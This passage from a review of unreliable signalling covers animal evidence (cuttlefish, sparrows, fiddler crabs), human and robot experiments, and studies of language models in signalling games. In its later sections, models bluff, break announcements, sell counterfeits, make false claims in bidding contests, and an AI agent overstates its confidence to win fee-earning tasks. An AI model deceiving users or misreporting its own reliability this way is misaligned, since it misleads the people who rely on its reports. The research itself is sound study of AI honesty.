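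In a meeting abstract, *Costs and benefits of unreliable signalling in males*, Bywater and Wilson write that unreliable signallers are much more common in nature than theory predicts. That depends on the theory. Some of the models described earlier can be stable even when most signals are false, so a high rate of deception is not in itself evidence against an equilibrium.

### Cuttlefish that show two faces

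Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012), in *It pays to cheat*, report that a male mourning cuttlefish courting a receptive female sometimes shows her male courtship patterns on one side of his body and shows a rival male female patterns on the other. The rival then does not disrupt the courtship. Males used this tactic 39% of the time when a single rival was present, which was the only social situation that suited it, and never used it in any other.

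Males took 39% of their opportunities to show a false female pattern, but that is not the share of female patterns that were false. If rivals saw nine real females for every such opportunity, only about 4% of the female patterns they saw would be false. Rivals could then do well by trusting the pattern, even though males often cheated when they could.

A male that cheats on some suitable occasions but not others might be following a mixed strategy, as at the hybrid equilibrium, or responding to something that observers did not record, such as how close the rival is. Repeated observations of the same males could help distinguish these explanations. Randomising would be more plausible if each male cheated only some of the time and no difference between the occasions predicted when he would cheat.

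Rowell and colleagues' several-audience model only partly fits these males, because they can send the two listeners different signals. Something else must stop them from cheating so often that rivals start to investigate every apparent female. Brown and colleagues note that theory attributes this limit largely to fear of reprisal, but a rate of 39% does not show whether rivals' reactions keep cheating at that level.

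Számadó lists other animals that mimic the opposite sex, including some bluegill sunfish, damselflies and garter snakes. Where mimicry is a lasting trait, biologists could count the mimics every year, which is much easier than tracking a display that a cuttlefish can switch on and off.

### Song sparrows that threaten too much or too little

Song sparrows may show a mixture of fixed types. Before attacking an intruder, a male often sings quietly or waves one wing at a time. Çağlar Akçay, Michael Beecher and Elizabeth Campbell simulated intruders by playing song through a loudspeaker to 69 territorial males in a Seattle park. They measured aggression by how close a male came and how often he flew around the speaker, and counted his quiet songs and wing waves as threats. The University of Washington's *Signalers vs. strong silent types* (2013) reports that each bird's levels of aggression and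 threat were consistent over time, and that some males regularly threatened more than others that were equally aggressive.

This consistency makes random noise a poor explanation for the scatter between threats and aggression. It also suggests that males differ from one another in lasting ways, rather than each choosing at random. These differences may be hard to exploit, however, because song sparrows in the park hold their territories all year, so a neighbour with a good memory could learn whose threats are empty.

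Receivers often respond to quiet song with aggression. In playback experiments, territorial males came closer to a stuffed sparrow when they heard quiet song than loud song. A male that exaggerates his willingness to fight therefore risks being attacked, much like a bluffer in Enquist's game.

Ball (2013) suggests that males that over-signal may be good bluffers, but finds it harder to explain males that attack with little warning. Számadó's explanation, frequency dependence, fits the over-signalling males better. In his mixtures, strong animals that signal weakness back down when a rival threatens. The sparrows that give little warning attack instead, like Hurd's Trojan sparrow, which cannot invade an honest population.

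Dishonest males of both kinds seem to live longer. *The fitness consequences of honesty* (Akçay 2015) found that less aggressive males survived longer if they gave more quiet song, while aggressive males survived longer if they gave less. Earlier research suggested that most dishonesty was of the second kind.

At a mixed equilibrium, honest and dishonest males should do equally well. If survival were all that mattered, selection would favour the dishonest males and the mixture would not be stable. Honest males might make up the difference by, for example, raising more young each year. Until someone measures that too, the survival data count slightly against an equilibrium. Akçay presents the signal's continued reliability as a puzzle.

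The experiment also leaves the rate of deception uncertain. The males were responding to a loudspeaker, which could not fight back, so the researchers could not see which of them would have carried out their threats against a real rival.

### Constraint, error or an unfinished arms race

Fiddler crabs may mislead rivals only because they cannot grow a better claw. Reaney and colleagues describe males with regrown claws as making the "best of a bad job", and National Geographic's *You Want A Piece of This?* raises the possibility of a limit on regeneration. Such a limit would explain where the false signals come from, but not why rivals still respond to claw size, which makes sense only if size is a good enough guide to strength.

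A constraint is therefore compatible with a stable mixture like Johnstone and Grafen's, in which chance sets the number of liars, but is an alternative to models like the hybrid, in which payoffs set that number. A constraint explains less about mantis shrimps, because moulting makes them soft but does not force them to threaten. In the arena, soft residents threatened about four times as often as hard ones.

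Receivers might also be making a mistake that evolution could correct. Reaney and colleagues suggest that *Uca mjoebergi* may fail to recognise regrown claws because they meet so few. But *Uca lactea* did not treat males with regrown claws differently either, although 21% of the males in the study had them. Perhaps the differences between regrown and original claws, such as missing teeth on the inside of the claw, are too small for a crab to see before a fight.

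If crabs cannot see which large claws are weak, responding to size can still be their best option. Error would be the better explanation if males kept retreating from large claws even where so many were weak that fighting would be the better choice. Biologists could check this by comparing what males gain by retreating with what they would gain by fighting.

A third possibility is that the mixture is part of an unfinished arms race. Deceivers may have found an advantage that receivers have yet to counter, in which case the mixture will not last. The survival advantage of dishonest sparrows fits this explanation, but it fits a stable mixture equally well if dishonesty has a hidden disadvantage elsewhere.

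Researchers cannot tell an arms race from an equilibrium by observing a population once. A population at a stable mixture should tend to return to it after a disturbance, while in an arms race signals or responses should keep changing. Even data from several generations could be misleading, because a steady fall in honesty might be the start of an arms race or the falling half of an oscillation around the hybrid equilibrium.

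### Changing the number of liars

A more direct test would change how common deception is and measure how the deceivers fare. Biologists could move male fiddler crabs between plots until 5% of residents in some plots and 40% in others had regrown claws. If rivals' distrust limits bluffing, intruders with original claws should challenge large-clawed residents more often in the 40% plots. The share of regrown claws already varies from 16% to 44% within *Uca annulipes*, so this species offers a natural version of the experiment.

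The researchers would need to record challenges and retreats separately from the results of fights, because bluffers' victories alone would not show whether rivals trusted their claws less. In a plot with many regrown claws, each bluffer also meets more rivals with weak claws, so he might win more fights even if rivals trusted his claw less. The researchers would also need to know whether crabs learn from experience. If males inherit their response to claw size, that response might not change within a season, however many weak claws they met.

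Measuring how receivers treat liars in other species would also help. Webster (2018) notes that research on honest signals has focused on the physiological cost of producing them and paid less attention to the costs of other animals' responses.

Robots could give researchers more control over what receivers see. In *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate*, researchers varied the claw size and waving speed of a robotic fiddler crab in the field. Wild males were more likely to stay above ground when the robot waved, especially if its claw was small, and they displayed for longer when it waved fast. The experiment did not test deception, but researchers could use similar robots to make large claws a less reliable sign of a dangerous rival. For example, some large-clawed robots could retreat whenever a male approached. If males learn from such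 encounters, they should gradually become less wary of large claws, and males with regrown claws should find it harder to bluff.

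## Do people and artificial agents settle into partial honesty?

Experimenters who work with people, robots or computer programs can set the payoffs and watch senders and receivers adjust, whereas biologists can rarely change how many animals in a population lie. If the players reach a mixed equilibrium, false signals should settle near a predicted rate, and receivers should become warier whenever lying rises above it.

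### People with a reason to lie

Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) tested the hybrid equilibrium on human subjects in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*. Signalling had a cost, but it was too low to align the two sides' interests, so theory predicted a partly informative signal. In a control condition, both sides wanted the same outcome. The subjects with conflicting interests learned to communicate, and the version published in 2020, *Communication without common interest*, concludes that partial communication can occur in such cases.

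The hybrid predicts this, but so do other explanations. People who are still learning a game, or who dislike lying, would also send informative but imperfect signals. In a later experiment, signals were only partly honest even where theory predicted complete honesty.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students in Budapest played games of 20 rounds. In each round, a computer made half the senders high quality and half low quality. Each sender chose a weak or a strong signal, and a receiver then gave or refused a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount for giving the prize to a high-quality sender as for refusing it to a low-quality one. Partners changed every round, and the experimenters varied how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one.

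| Extra cost to low-quality senders | Extra cost to high-quality senders | Honest signals | Responses that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 200 | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Signals were most honest when lying cost a lot and honesty cost little. The total amount honest senders paid made no significant difference. Honesty was 59% when the strong signal earned them 100 forints, 57% when it was free and 60% when they had to pay 100. This supports the argument that honesty depends on what a liar would lose rather than on what honest senders pay.

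In the last condition, a liar paid 1,500 forints for a prize worth 1,200, so nobody should have lied and every high-quality sender should have used the strong signal. By the final rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided the strong signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used it. At least 87% of strong signals were therefore true. Most of the remaining confusion came from high-quality senders who stayed with the weak signal.

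Those senders were giving up money, because receivers gave the prize after 80% of strong signals and 36% of weak ones. A strong signal therefore brought in about 530 forints more on average than a weak one, and it cost a high-quality sender only 200 more. High-quality senders gradually switched to the strong signal, which suggests that many were still learning. Someone who saw only the final rates might have mistaken this learning for a stable mixture.

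This game would be a sharp test of the hybrid equilibrium if only a third of senders were high quality and a lie cost 600 forints. Half of the low-quality senders should then lie, making half of all strong signals false, and receivers should give after half of the strong signals. If a lie cost 900 forints instead, receivers should give after 75% of strong signals, while low-quality senders should lie as often as before, as in the begging game. We would not expect this pattern if senders simply disliked lying.

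People also tell the truth more than theory predicts when they can send any message without penalty. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a game in which a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants to be right, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, the bias. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium is an example of partial pooling: the sender truthfully reports only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the receiver guesses 0.13 or 0.63. The cutoff is 0.26 because a sender with that number wants a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both guesses.

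Human senders reveal less as their bias grows, but they often reveal more than they would in equilibrium. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether this happens because most experiments restrict what senders can write. Senders still revealed more than predicted when they could write freely, so the restricted format does not fully explain the excess.

### Robots that gave away food

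Engineers can evolve the control programs of robots with genetic algorithms like the one Hamblin and Hurd used. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes a 2007 experiment in which Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved small groups of robots that searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. Robots that could signal with lights eventually performed significantly better than those that could not.

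Communication evolved readily among robots when group members were genetically similar or when selection acted on whole groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved deceptive signals, and their groups collected less food.

Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller followed this in 2009 with robots that competed for a single food source. The robots initially flashed their lights at random, but successful ones gathered at the food and made that area the brightest, so others evolved to head for the light. Because each newcomer added competition, selection then favoured robots that turned off their lights near food. The light became a much poorer guide to the food, but it always gave away some information.

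The robots' signals settled at a low level of information because concealment became less useful as it spread. When light was only slightly more common near food, few rivals followed it, and a robot gained almost nothing by hiding its own. Selection against flashing was then too weak to remove the variation that mutation kept adding, so individual robots still differed widely in how they signalled.

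Two evolving sides reached this stable mixture from random behaviour, so it is some of the best evidence that partial honesty can last. It differs from the hybrid equilibrium, in which healthy chicks do equally well by lying or staying silent. Among the robots, concealment was always slightly better, and mutation kept it from becoming complete.

### Language models that bluff and challenge

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play thousands of games in which one side sends messages and the other decides what to believe. Many experiments with such games only measure how often the models deceive. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), for example, compares 18 models' messages with their actions. Testing for a mixed equilibrium also requires a predicted rate of lying and receivers that can change how much they trust the messages.

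Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, come closest. In their game, two models each receive a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each model also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

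A challenger breaks even when a third of claims are false. In the equilibrium they calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so exactly a third of claims are false. Their solution for the thresholds implies the following rates of challenge.

| Claim | Claims that are false | Claims that the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 19% |
| 5 | 33% | 38% |
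| 6 | 33% | 56% |

Higher claims earn more, so bluffers would all choose them unless those claims were challenged more often. The logic is the same as in the inspection game.

The models did not play the equilibrium, in which players with a 3 or lower bluff two-thirds of the time. Individual models' actual rates ranged from 11% to 73%. The rate across all models moved between 48% and 64% over ten rounds without approaching a fixed level. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rejected the equilibrium's detailed predictions for every model they could test. They predicted new choices at least as well by assuming that each model had its own fixed tendency to bluff as by using any equilibrium they tried.

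They also varied the description of the game but not the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and at least 65% under two less detailed ones, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three. An equilibrium depends on payoffs, so a model playing one should not have bluffed eight times as often because the wording changed.

An earlier version of the paper reported that bluffing converged on a predicted rate of 34%. That prediction was based on the wrong payoffs, and the apparent convergence was largely due to a software fault. Two models often ran out of space and returned empty answers, which the program recorded as honest claims of 1. These false records lowered the average bluffing rate towards 34%.

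### Language models that exaggerate openly

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. On a scale from 0 (a useless message) to 1 (a fully revealing one), the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18 when the bias is 0.12. The models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often ignored the required format.

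The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. A model with a bias of 0.12, for instance, would report 0.40 as 0.52. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it could subtract the exaggeration and recover the true number, and the sender gained nothing by exaggerating.

This cannot be an equilibrium, because a sender facing a receiver that subtracts 0.12 would do better by adding 0.24. The receiver would then learn to subtract 0.24, and so on. In the experiment the models never saw the receiver's response, so this escalation could not start. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

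Some models could have played the equilibrium. When told how many intervals it had, models trained to reason at length named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other models almost never did. The experiment measures how far models depart from equilibrium when nobody responds to them, but not whether experience would bring them closer.

### Trust over repeated rounds

Receivers had more opportunity to respond in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

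In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each had an incentive to order the expensive meal. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 all went against their announcements in the first round. Only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92. Agents running GPT-5.2 went against at least 90% of their announcements in every round, and trust among them stayed close to 1.

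Trust therefore followed honesty, but there is less evidence that lying responded to trust. When agents running Claude chose how much to contribute to a shared pool, broken announcements fell from nearly 100% to 8% while trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19. If agents gain more from lying when others are trusting, this increase in trust should have tempted some of them to lie again. The prospect of later rounds may have made honesty worthwhile, which is a different mechanism from a hybrid equilibrium.

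A broken announcement is also not always deceptive. In the restaurant game, agents running Llama 4 Maverick nearly always announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Because they did this so consistently, their announcements carried almost no information.

Groups that mixed different models adjusted worst. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, so one side earned more from the first round, and the gap was still there after ten rounds.

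### Markets and bidding contests

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers. Buyers could not see a product's quality before buying it. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high quality. When only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating, about 13% of sales were counterfeit.

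In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A seller caught lying then lost $2 overall. Counterfeits fell to 3% of sales, and buyers bought 29% more. Buyers learned the true quality after each purchase and a challenge cost only $1, so they had good reason to challenge every false backed claim. The deposit works much like the penalties that keep conventional signals honest, so backed claims should move towards full honesty.

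The comparison shows that different rules produce different amounts of lying, but not that buyers' distrust held lying at a particular level under either set of rules. Lying also varied greatly with other details. Under ratings alone, counterfeit sales averaged 46 per run, but fewer than ten when the sellers could exchange messages and faced financial pressure.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about evolution. Language models bid for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that could not check them. Even without permission to deceive, six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round contests. The researchers then let the models revise their strategies after a session. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max raised its share of wins from 12% to 56% and lied more.

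Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment does not test whether it is. They would have needed to start with a population of liars, add a few honest bidders and see whether honesty spread. The models also revised their strategies only once, and the client was always GPT-4o, with no chance to learn from bad contracts. A client that discovered the lies might have stopped believing bidders' claims, and deception might then have lost its advantage.

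Among these experiments with language models, only Pechon-Elkins and Chun's compares the models' lying with an exact mixed equilibrium in a game where receivers can adjust, and the lying did not match the equilibrium. The others show that models deceive at very different rates in different games, but not that those rates are stable.

### What AI reports would need

The same models could apply to an AI system that reports on its own work, but only if its interests conflict with its user's. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) give an example in which an AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task and the user decides whether to delegate it. The agent earns a fee for every task it gets, even if it fails, so it gains from some tasks that a well-informed user would keep. The researchers argue that such a motive can arise without anyone designing it, since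 training on human feedback can also produce manipulative behaviour.

They prove that complete honesty is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If users believed that every report was honest, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without harming its reputation. In the last round, agents that care only about fees always report high confidence if users respond to it. Users can still gain by acting on the reports if enough other agents are honest, much as donors tolerate a minority of cheats in Johnstone and Grafen's model.

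Suppose agents have a 90% chance of success on 40% of tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, and a user wants to delegate only if the chance is at least 60%. She should act on reports of high confidence as long as at least a third of agents are honest. If exactly a third are honest, half of those reports are false.

Stability would also require false reports to become less common when users stop believing them. Training could have this effect if it rewarded agents based on how users responded and users learned from the results. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) sets up a simple version in which one program learns how truthful its advice should be while another learns whether to follow it.

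The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested responded only partly in this way. They told it its true chance of success, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed more when immediate fees mattered more than future ones, whether its reputation was fragile or secure, although theory predicts this only when its reputation is fragile. Users in this game see the agent's results only when they delegate to it, so once they stop trusting it, they cannot learn from its results whether it has become more reliable.
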